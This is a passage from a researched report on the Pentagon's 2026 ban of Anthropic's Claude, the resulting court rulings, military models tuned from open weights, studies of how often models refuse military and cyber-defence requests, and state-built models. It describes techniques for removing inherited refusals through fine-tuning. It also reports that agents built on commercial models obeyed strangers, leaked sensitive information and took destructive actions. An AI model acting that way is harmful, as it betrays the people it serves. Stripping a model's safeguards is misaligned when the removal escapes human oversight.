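Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, six months after the ban. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but objected to the accompanying punishments: a ban on Anthropic doing business with any federal agency, and an order that no defence contractor deal with Anthropic at all, even on work unrelated to the military.

By then, the government no longer relied on the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

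Lin found that the only complaint specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it. According to Michael's memo, they had lost that trust partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. Michael had written in an email on March 4 that a deal was "very close", which made it harder to believe that he regarded Anthropic as a saboteur.

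### The ruling against Anthropic in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The courts disagreed partly because the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
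|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
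| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing before the penalty | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

Katsas's argument depends on the word "manipulate". Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to decline any request to match Americans' phone locations with their card payments, and announced this openly. Anthropic would not intend to harm the Pentagon, but the agency with the bulk data could no longer use the model for this matching. In Katsas's reading, Anthropic would have manipulated how the product works, whatever its motive. Anthropic had argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" make the whole definition require bad intent, but he held that people can manipulate something without meaning any harm.

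To show that the danger was real, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". He pointed out that trained limits had already stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested, and cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation.

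This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, but both can be true because Anthropic could still train its next model to refuse whatever the contract forbids. The Pentagon might discover such refusals by testing the new model with prompts that imitate real work. But testers can try only so many prompts, and the model might first refuse in a situation they hadn't thought to include.

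The evidence from past refusals is weaker. The government's main example in the California case was the CDC's trouble with the commercial version of Claude. That version has real-time safeguards that can intervene, so the refusals may have come from a filter rather than the model's training. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything.

Anthropic told the Pentagon during the negotiations that the problem was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the health agency was unhappy with the outcome or suspected malice. The refusals don't show that Anthropic used training to enforce a contract.

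The dispute over the military operation arose from an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, which Michael took as questioning whether the use was proper. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

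Katsas has a point about engineering, because an army can't rely on a system that might decline an order for reasons the army didn't choose. But this is a reason to buy a different model, which both courts agreed the Pentagon may do. The same concern applies to the replacements, which may also decline some requests. Read literally, the decision would let a defence secretary designate almost any of these models, provided he also found that removing it was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

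A secretary is most likely to use this power on a company already in a dispute with him. The ruling therefore raises the chance that a company that refuses will lose its business with defence contractors as well as the sale.

Keeping restrictions in the contract and out of the model's weights may not protect a developer. The majority was concerned about what Anthropic was willing and able to train into a model, and any developer that insists on a ban could train its next model to follow that ban.

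### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, The Vanguard USA reported. The company also claimed that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections for suppliers and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. It argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

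The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18. It told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending at that point.

A win for Anthropic would lift the designation, and contractors could use Claude in Pentagon work again if their contracts allowed it. But the Pentagon could still decline to buy from Anthropic, and it has much less need for Claude now that it has moved its systems to other models.

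### A test of willing suppliers

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' frontier models. This was close to the easiest kind of substitution because OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts and had all agreed to lawful-use terms for at least some of their work. A new supplier might have taken much longer. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. At that pace, a company starting in February 2026 would have been cleared in August 2027.

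The case therefore supports the claim that a government can get around one developer's refusal when the developer's competitors are willing to sell. This took the Pentagon about seven months. How well the replacements perform is less certain, because the only public comparison on classified work comes from Michael.

The Pentagon replaced Claude for work that Anthropic was willing to support, such as sorting intelligence and studying possible targets in Iran. Anthropic refused only mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials haven't said whether they now use another model for either, and OpenAI's contract also limits both. So the Pentagon has shown that it can do without Anthropic, but not that it has gone ahead with the uses Anthropic refused.

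If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have needed engineers who could tune an open-weight model or train a new one, and the result would have had to be good enough for Maven. Moving analysts from Claude to ChatGPT didn't test whether the Pentagon could meet either requirement.

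## Military models tuned from open weights

Even if every frontier developer had turned the Pentagon down, its engineers could have built on existing work. Companies and soldiers had been adapting freely available models for military use since at least 2024, and one of the adapted models was running on classified networks about a year before the dispute with Anthropic began.

### Two early models built on Llama

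Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, announced Defense Llama in November 2024. Its engineers had fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to help officials plan operations and study adversaries' weaknesses. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) gives the example of a planner who asks how an enemy might attack an American base and then works out how to counter the attack. Only government users can use the model, through Scale's Donovan platform.

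Scale AI built Defense Llama partly because other models kept refusing requests. Dan Tadross, a Marine Corps reservist who ran the company's federal work, said that even models set up for approved officials on secure networks still declined some questions about war planning. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, he said that an officer in the middle of an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" and would slam the laptop closed.

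Scale trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It also gave the model examples of preferred answers that followed the intelligence agencies' style guides, because officers had little confidence in replies that read like social media posts.

Tadross then put the same questions to Defense Llama and to a commercial model that the article doesn't name. He asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a civilian building nearby. The commercial model's reply was an apology that the question was out of its scope, while Defense Llama's reply covered the hardness of the target, the distance to the civilians and other factors. Defense Llama also described the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which the other model refused to do. But the seller chose both questions, and the article doesn't assess the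 advice on munitions. Neither Scale nor DefenseScoop published a refusal rate.

There is little evidence of real use. Tadross said some staff at combatant commands and other military groups already had access, but he wouldn't name the units or the networks.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military tool they had built by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B, an early version of Meta's Llama (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). Two of the six were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions, and later perhaps to help with strategic planning and command.

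The paper claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but it didn't define capability or say whether the army had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records could achieve much, calling them a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used in ordinary training. That comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already had that training, and needed new data only to adapt it. Still, 100,000 records is small even for fine-tuning, and an American company later used 16 times as many.

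Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce the ban, since anyone can download the weights. On the day Scale unveiled Defense Llama, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American defence agencies. In practice, researchers in both militaries could build on Llama with or without Meta's permission.

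Chinese researchers also need American base models less than they once did, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models. A Chinese military team can adapt one of these without asking any foreign company.

### EdgeRunner's offline models

EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the paper on military refusals, sells models that run on a soldier's own laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for wanting this: in a war, an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it, and even in peacetime, security rules keep classified work off public networks.

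The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They automated most of the work. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it, and a third discarded bad pairs and repaired those with minor faults.

The company then compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, one of the best models in the world at the time, on four private sets of military questions. Each model answered at three settings, which control how long it reasons before replying. Across the 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven, which the company describes as parity.

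A tie here means only that the difference was too small to rule out chance. On 142 questions about cyber operations, EdgeRunner 20B made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, but this still counted as a tie because the set was so small. One of the two losses came on questions for combat medics, where the tuned model made about 69% more errors at the highest setting.

The questions also suited the tuned model. They were about facts in official manuals, and the researchers generated many of them with a version of the automated process that had produced the training data, though they searched for overlapping questions and removed them. The study is therefore decent evidence that a small model can be tuned to answer questions about military doctrine roughly as well as a frontier model, but much weaker evidence about how well it would plan an operation or sort conflicting intelligence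 reports.

In September 2025, EdgeRunner AI offered Pentagon staff free assistants for logistics, combat medicine and combat arms (EdgeRunner AI, 2025). It announced research agreements with the Army and Air Force laboratories the next month, and The Defense Post's *EdgeRunner AI to Pilot Generative Chatbot on US Air Force's Private Network* described a planned trial on an unclassified network. In April 2026, the Space Force awarded the company a six-month contract to install its platform and build an assistant for procurement staff, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*.

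That month the company also released WarClaw, software that lets a model carry out longer jobs, such as searching databases, interpreting intelligence reports and drafting briefings. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) mentions agreements with Special Operations Command and the school that trains special forces, as well as work to put EdgeRunner's software on submarines and warships. These are trials, installations and research projects. The announcements don't include the number of people using the models or the name of any operation that relied on them.

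Buyers would also have to check the company's safety claims. Washington Technology contrasted WarClaw with agents that ran Claude or Kimi models in a program called OpenClaw. Scientists from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere had found that those agents sometimes obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on a computer. But EdgeRunner AI describes WarClaw as a hardened layer "based on the popular OpenClaw agent framework". The hardening may have fixed these faults, though neither account includes a test showing that it did.

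### The Army's chatbot and a platform for sale

The Army's CamoGPT is the best evidence that soldiers will use a military chatbot. The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping it in 2024, and thousands of people used it daily for answers drawn from Army doctrine and training material, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). The article doesn't identify the underlying model, so CamoGPT is better evidence of demand for such tools than of what open weights can do.

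The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* describes a team of just three service members and five contractors who hoped to develop a language model specifically for the Army, because it would handle military acronyms better and base its advice on doctrine. A government probably needs far fewer people to run and adapt a model than to train one from scratch.

By January 2026, the Army had turned CamoGPT back into a research project. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the tool had become popular "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution". The Air Force was phasing out its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, and the Marine Corps was also moving to the commercial models on GenAI.mil. Orders from senior leaders may have driven some of this shift, but it still suggests that the services saw their own chatbots as stopgaps until they could get Gemini or ChatGPT.

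The Army continued with the idea in August 2026, when the same centre and EdgeRunner announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model fine-tuned partly on CamoGPT data and intended for machines with no outside connection. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* repeats the company's claim that the model cut errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. The 37% figure is presumably the best result among the six. The announcement doesn't name the base model.

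Agencies can also buy software to do the tuning themselves. Salesforce launched one such platform, Missionforce Foundry, in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*, an agency can use the platform to train and run open-weight models inside its own networks, including classified ones, and owns the resulting weights.

Salesforce demonstrated the platform by tuning one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to spot wildfires in satellite images. In the company's own tests, the share of fires detected rose from 26% to 88.4% with no increase in false alarms. Tuning can evidently improve performance a lot on a narrow task, but the demonstration didn't test its effect on refusals, because models don't usually refuse to look for fires. The one customer the article names, a wildfire intelligence company, was still exploring the product.

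Buying a platform like this again makes the government depend on a supplier, which could attach conditions or refuse to sell. But the government would be in a stronger position than it was with Claude, because it could take the weights to another contractor. CSIS compared access to weights with access to the technical data for repairing aircraft. The Army valued such data enough to reject a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper when choosing its new assault aircraft.

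| Model or tool | Base model | Stated purpose | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama (2024) | Llama 3 | Planning operations and studying adversaries | Scale said some combatant-command staff had access |
| ChatBIT (2024) | Llama 2 13B | Processing intelligence and informing operational decisions | A research paper, with no confirmation of service use |
| EdgeRunner 20B (2025) | gpt-oss-20b | Answering military questions offline | The company calls it a research model |
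| EdgeRunner-Camo (2026) | Not named | Army questions on isolated machines | Announced for EdgeRunner's platform; no user numbers |
| Missionforce Foundry (2026) | The agency's choice, including Nvidia's Nemotron | Letting agencies tune and run their own models | No government user named |

### A test with 221 military prompts

All of these projects inherit habits from the base model, including its tendency to refuse requests. In a 2026 study, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner tried to measure this tendency with 221 prompts that US Army veterans wrote without AI. One veteran with 20 years in the Special Forces wrote most of them. Each prompt had to be realistic, common in military work, and likely to make a current model refuse.

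The researchers gave the prompts to 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "i can't" and "i'm unable". If it found one, another language model judged whether the tested model had refused on safety grounds, deflected with a vague reply, or lacked the knowledge to answer. Blank replies went into a separate category because they probably came from runtime filters. All other replies counted as answers.

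They had first tried having the judge assess every reply, without the phrase search. It often labelled a full answer as a refusal, apparently because the violent content triggered the judge's safety training. The two-step method avoids many of these mistakes, but it counts a vague reply as an answer if the reply contains none of the listed phrases. An "answer" may also be wrong, since the test measures willingness and not accuracy.

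| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused or deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 32.0% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Tuned from open weights | 63.7% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% | 45.7% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 40.0% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 42.1% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 38.0% | 61.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0% |
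| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Tuned from open weights | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

With 221 prompts, chance could explain a gap of four or five points, such as the one between Claude and Grok, but not the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2.

In 2026, the Pentagon expelled the company whose commercial model answered nearly half of these prompts and moved work to a company whose commercial model answered about one in 25. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use", but a model it sold refused more than half of the prompts. A company's willingness to sign a contract evidently predicts little about what its standard model will do. The Pentagon doesn't have to use the standard versions, and these results may help explain why it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

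Claude's blank replies show how much a filter can affect a score. If Anthropic had switched off the filters and Claude had answered every prompt that produced a blank, its score would have risen to about 59%. The score without filters would probably be lower than that, because the model might have refused some of those prompts itself.

How often a model answers also depends on its settings. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, answered 58.1% of the prompts when it replied immediately and only 16.6% when it reasoned first. A buyer who tested it in one mode and used it in the other would see a very different answer rate from the one they measured.

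### Refusals that survived the tuning

The most useful result for a government is the comparison between the two models at the bottom of the table. EdgeRunner 20B is gpt-oss-20b after further training on 1.6 million military records, and it answered exactly the same share of the veterans' prompts as the original. The researchers also tested both models on two larger sets of prompts written by language models. Both models answered 4.3% of the prompts in one set. In the other, which contained 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, the tuned model answered 22.1% and the original 20.7%.

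So the tuning had added a great deal of military knowledge to the model but had done little to make it answer soldiers' questions. EdgeRunner had advertised the same model as equal to GPT-5 on military tasks a few months before. The claims don't contradict each other, because a model can contain the information in a field manual and still refuse to discuss an ambush. But a commander who had read only the first paper would have expected a much more useful assistant.

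The purpose of the training probably explains this. The researchers chose settings intended to add knowledge without disturbing the model's reasoning and general ability, so it isn't surprising that the refusals also remained. Scale, by contrast, set out to reduce refusals in Defense Llama, and its demonstration suggests that it had some success. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, and assumes that the model will then answer military questions, may discover in the field that it still refuses them.

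EdgeRunner Medium scored far better, at 63.7%. The company made it by fine-tuning Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. The researchers didn't test the original Mistral model, so the tuning may have removed many refusals, or the original may have already answered most of the prompts. Running the 221 prompts on the original would be an easy way to find out.

The choice of base model seems to matter a lot. Among the open-weight models in the test, the share of prompts answered ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 2.9% for the larger gpt-oss model, so a government could avoid many refusals just by choosing a different model. An American agency might find DeepSeek R1 hard to accept because it is Chinese, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout was not very far behind. The two Nemotron models answered 35.3% and 24.7%, so an agency that tuned a related model on Missionforce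 Foundry should measure its refusals before relying on it.

A government that starts from open weights can remove most of the refusals it inherits. Researchers did this with the third military model in the study and measured only a small drop in performance on other tasks, but the drop was much larger when they tried to remove nearly all refusals.

It is harder to decide which refusals a model should keep after tuning. Scale included humanitarian law in Defense Llama's training, which might make the model more likely to object to an unlawful target, but nobody has published a test of that. The veterans' prompts can't test it, because EdgeRunner considers them all legitimate and counts every refusal as a failure. A fuller test would add requests that a soldier shouldn't make and check whether a tuned model still refused them.

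### How far the answer rates apply

EdgeRunner AI's own 20B model did poorly in the study, which makes the study look more honest than ordinary marketing, but the result also helps the company sell purpose-built military models. In its Space Force announcement, the company told customers that even models with military fine-tuning "still refuse too frequently".

Outsiders can't easily check whether the prompts are as reasonable as the company says, because it keeps the veterans' set private on national security grounds. Members of the US military and civil servants may ask to audit it. The researchers checked their scoring by hand as they developed it but left a formal comparison with human judgments for later. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time.

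The prompts were also deliberately chosen to be difficult. The veterans looked for common questions, but the paper doesn't estimate what share of military requests resemble them. If one request in 50 did, a model that refused 97% of those and answered everything else would refuse about 2% of all requests. That rate could be intolerable for a special forces team but barely noticeable in a logistics office.

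Some reporting has missed this distinction. Washington Technology wrote that agents built on well-known models reject military commanders' orders "some 98 percent of the time". That figure matches the highest refusal rate in the study, 98.2%, which came from Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite model. DeepSeek R1 refused only about a quarter of the same questions outright.

The rates also don't describe what the Pentagon uses now. Every public model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers didn't test Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or any other government version. The finding about inherited refusals should hold longer than the individual scores because it compares a model with its own base. But it comes from one pair of models, and a different base or different training records might give another result.

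### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

A second study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of hand-picked prompts by using 2,390 requests that participants made while competing in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in an authorised contest, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

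The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These rates are far below those for EdgeRunner's prompts, as one would expect when nobody has chosen the requests to provoke refusals.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", which defenders can hardly avoid, and 11.2% of those that didn't, a ratio of 2.72. But the listed words by themselves predicted refusals poorly. The meaning of the whole prompt predicted them much better, so the models were probably reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

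The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. They refused half of the requests that had both a sign of authorisation and an attack-related word.

This may partly reflect which students explained themselves, since people are more likely to mention permission when a request sounds suspicious. To check, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the claim of permission, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. That supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so retrying only the refused requests would have lowered the rate somewhat even with the same wording.

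The scoring is a bigger problem, because a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a computer virus might well contain either. This would inflate the refusal rate most for requests that mention attacks, so the true ratio may be smaller than 2.72. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. They describe those 200 as a random sample, which is odd because the program counted only 12.2% of the whole collection as refusals.

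The study's authors work at Scale AI, which sells Defense Llama, but their basic finding is still plausible. An attacker can type "I'm authorised" as easily as a defender can. A public chatbot has no way to check the claim, but a military network can identify users by their logins.

Refusal rates also varied widely by task. Campbell and colleagues reported rates of 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences, 34.3% for analysing malware and 0% for searching activity logs. Of the tasks in the competition, log analysis is the closest to what the agency with the bulk data wants to do, so an open-weight model might do that job without refusing, even with all its inherited refusals intact.

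## Models built by states and what they still depend on

An agency that tunes an open-weight model doesn't need a seller, but it still depends on a company having published a good model. A government could avoid that dependence by training a model from scratch. Several governments have announced "sovereign" models, and in March 2026 some news reports suggested that the Pentagon was building its own replacement for Claude.

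Officials and reporters use "sovereign" and "government-owned" for three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Who makes the next version | Whose refusal would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model on government servers | Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks | The company | The company's |
| A national company's model with state backing | Mistral's models in French public offices | The company, under some state influence | The company's, though the state can press it harder |
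| A model trained by a state body | Switzerland's Apertus | The state body | That of its suppliers and its own staff |

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for governments written partly by people who built the Swiss and Singaporean models. It counts a model as government-built even if a private company makes it, as long as the government has enough influence over the company. This definition is reasonable for industrial policy, but it hides the possibility that the company might refuse. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to supply AI for public administration. Under the plan, the system would run in European data centres, and a board of European nationals would oversee it. An American company's refusal would therefore matter less to the two governments, but Mistral could still object to a particular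 use.

### What the Pentagon was building in March 2026

On March 17, less than three weeks after the ban on Claude, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) cited Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in reporting that the department was working to "develop alternatives". Some outlets, including The Mainstream in *Pentagon moves to replace Anthropic AI with new in-house and partner models* (2026), took him to mean that the Pentagon was making models itself.

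Stanley's own words don't support that. He said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", as quoted in eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. "Government-owned" describes the environments, meaning the servers and networks, and Stanley didn't say who owned the models. He added that engineering work on the models had begun, which could mean training but could just as well mean security testing and connecting a finished model to the Pentagon's software.

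Stanley also expected the models to be ready for operational use "very soon", which makes training from scratch unlikely. The main training run for Switzerland's largest model took about three months, after much preparation, and that model was far smaller than frontier models. Bloomberg wrote of efforts to "install" a different model, and heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* likewise took Stanley to mean integrating existing models.

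Later events also point to hosting. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026), the agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data. By September, Emil Michael was saying that ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude. The Pentagon may also have a secret training programme, but Stanley's statement isn't evidence of one.

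Hosting a model still gives the Pentagon some protection if the developer changes its mind, but only where the Pentagon controls the machines. OpenAI runs the safety software for its own classified service, so in that respect the Pentagon depends more on OpenAI than it did on Anthropic.

### National programmes

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Lu and colleagues explain that the project began as a way to find out whether Alps, Switzerland's new publicly funded supercomputer, could train large models. The team also wanted to show that a developer could respect the rights of people whose data it used.

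*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing for the largest model at more than six million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), credits a grant from the supercomputing centre, so the team didn't pay a market price. Lu and colleagues list costs for two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, that both come to about $2 per GPU hour. At that rate, six million hours would cost about $12 million. Lu and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run. That would bring the total to between $14 million and $48 million, before salaries and data.

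The Pentagon could easily afford this, since in 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. But the estimate is for a model of Apertus's size, and Lu and colleagues warn that the resources needed grow rapidly with model size.

Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project began in late 2022, mainly to teach local engineers how to build language models. Its first version, released in late 2023, was trained from scratch in two small sizes, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. After that, leading developers were using so much computing and text that the team considered training from scratch impractical, particularly because it could use only text it had a legal right to. The team switched to further training open-weight models on Southeast Asian languages.

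Building on an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. The 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3, which the team built on Meta's Llama, took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus needed for a model of the same size. The ratio is approximate because the chips weren't identical, but the difference explains why a government might accept someone else's base model, including the refusals its developer trained into it.

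The United Arab Emirates has both trained its own models and tuned a foreign one. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research body in Abu Dhabi, trains the Falcon models. K2 Think, a "sovereign" model from a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42, began in September 2025 as a tuned version of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university later built a second version on its own base model.

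In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model, with about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) in support. It dropped two of them in January 2026. One was Naver Cloud, which had used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided that its model didn't meet the requirement for independent development. The ministry evidently saw borrowed weights as a dependence to avoid, even though Alibaba could no longer withdraw them.

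In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model. The country's national AI programme has a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, which also covers computing for start-ups, data and training.

| Programme | Who builds the model | Size and computing | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public universities and a national computing centre | 70 billion parameters; 4,096 Nvidia chips | Open research and public use |
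| Falcon-H1 (UAE) | State-backed research institute | 34 billion; 4,096 Nvidia chips | General use, with Arabic versions |
| K2 Think (UAE) | University and G42 | 32 billion in the first version | Reasoning, especially mathematics and code |
| SEA-LION v3 (Singapore) | Government-funded team, from Llama | 70 billion; 192 Nvidia chips | Southeast Asian languages |
| National model project (South Korea) | Competing companies | Varies by team | A domestic rival to foreign models |
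| National AI programme (India) | Sarvam AI and other developers | Varies by developer | Indian languages and public services |
| Military agreement (France) | Mistral | Mistral's existing models and services | Defence |

Only the French agreement was made specifically for the armed forces. France's armed forces ministry announced it in January 2026, and it lets military bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. France is buying from a national champion, so it would still matter if Mistral decided not to support some use.

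Police and militaries can use a published model even if it was built for civilian purposes. The agency with the bulk data could download Apertus and run it on its own machines without the Swiss universities ever knowing. These models may or may not do such work as well as the best commercial ones.

### The Air Force chatbot that ran on commercial models

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the US Air Force's NIPRGPT chatbot but didn't train the language models that generated its answers, so NIPRGPT doesn't count as a state-built model.

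The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes a platform that let staff use language models, along with software that looked up relevant passages in their documents and added them to the prompt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, the models were customised versions of public ones, reportedly including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The Air Force never published a list of the models, but its spokesperson called NIPRGPT "a set of commercial tools integrated by industry" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, so the platform did depend on commercial technology.

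The February 2026 ban would also have applied to the Air Force's own chatbot if it had still been running with Claude among its models. Owning the platform made it easier for the Air Force to swap models, but it still had to get them from companies.

The Air Force meant NIPRGPT to be temporary. When it launched in June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it "an experimental bridge" while the service explored commercial products. More than 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it. The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold.

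The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, at first with only Gemini. The Air Force had planned to keep its chatbot, NIPRGPT, running into 2026, but closed it at the end of December when a contract expired. Users had three weeks to move. Their chat histories would disappear, uploaded files didn't transfer automatically, and the Air Force provided no tool for exporting them.

Officials retired NIPRGPT because they had a commercial replacement for the whole department. The official accounts don't mention refusals as a reason. Officials still described the new models as if the department owned them. Lopez's Pentagon news article, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, called the first of them "the department's special version of Gemini".

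NIPRGPT would have been little use to the agency with the bulk data in any case, because its rules prohibited users from entering personally identifiable information, which almost certainly would have included phone-location records. A government that controls its own platform can set limits as strict as any company's, but it can also repeal them.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel's military intelligence had a stronger reason to train its own model, and data that no AI company could match. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, was training a language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about specific people, such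 as whether two of them had ever met.

The army set up a team to explore the technology after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI refused the team direct access to its model and permission to install it on the unit's offline system. The article doesn't give OpenAI's reasons. The team also found that existing models handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects in its recordings.

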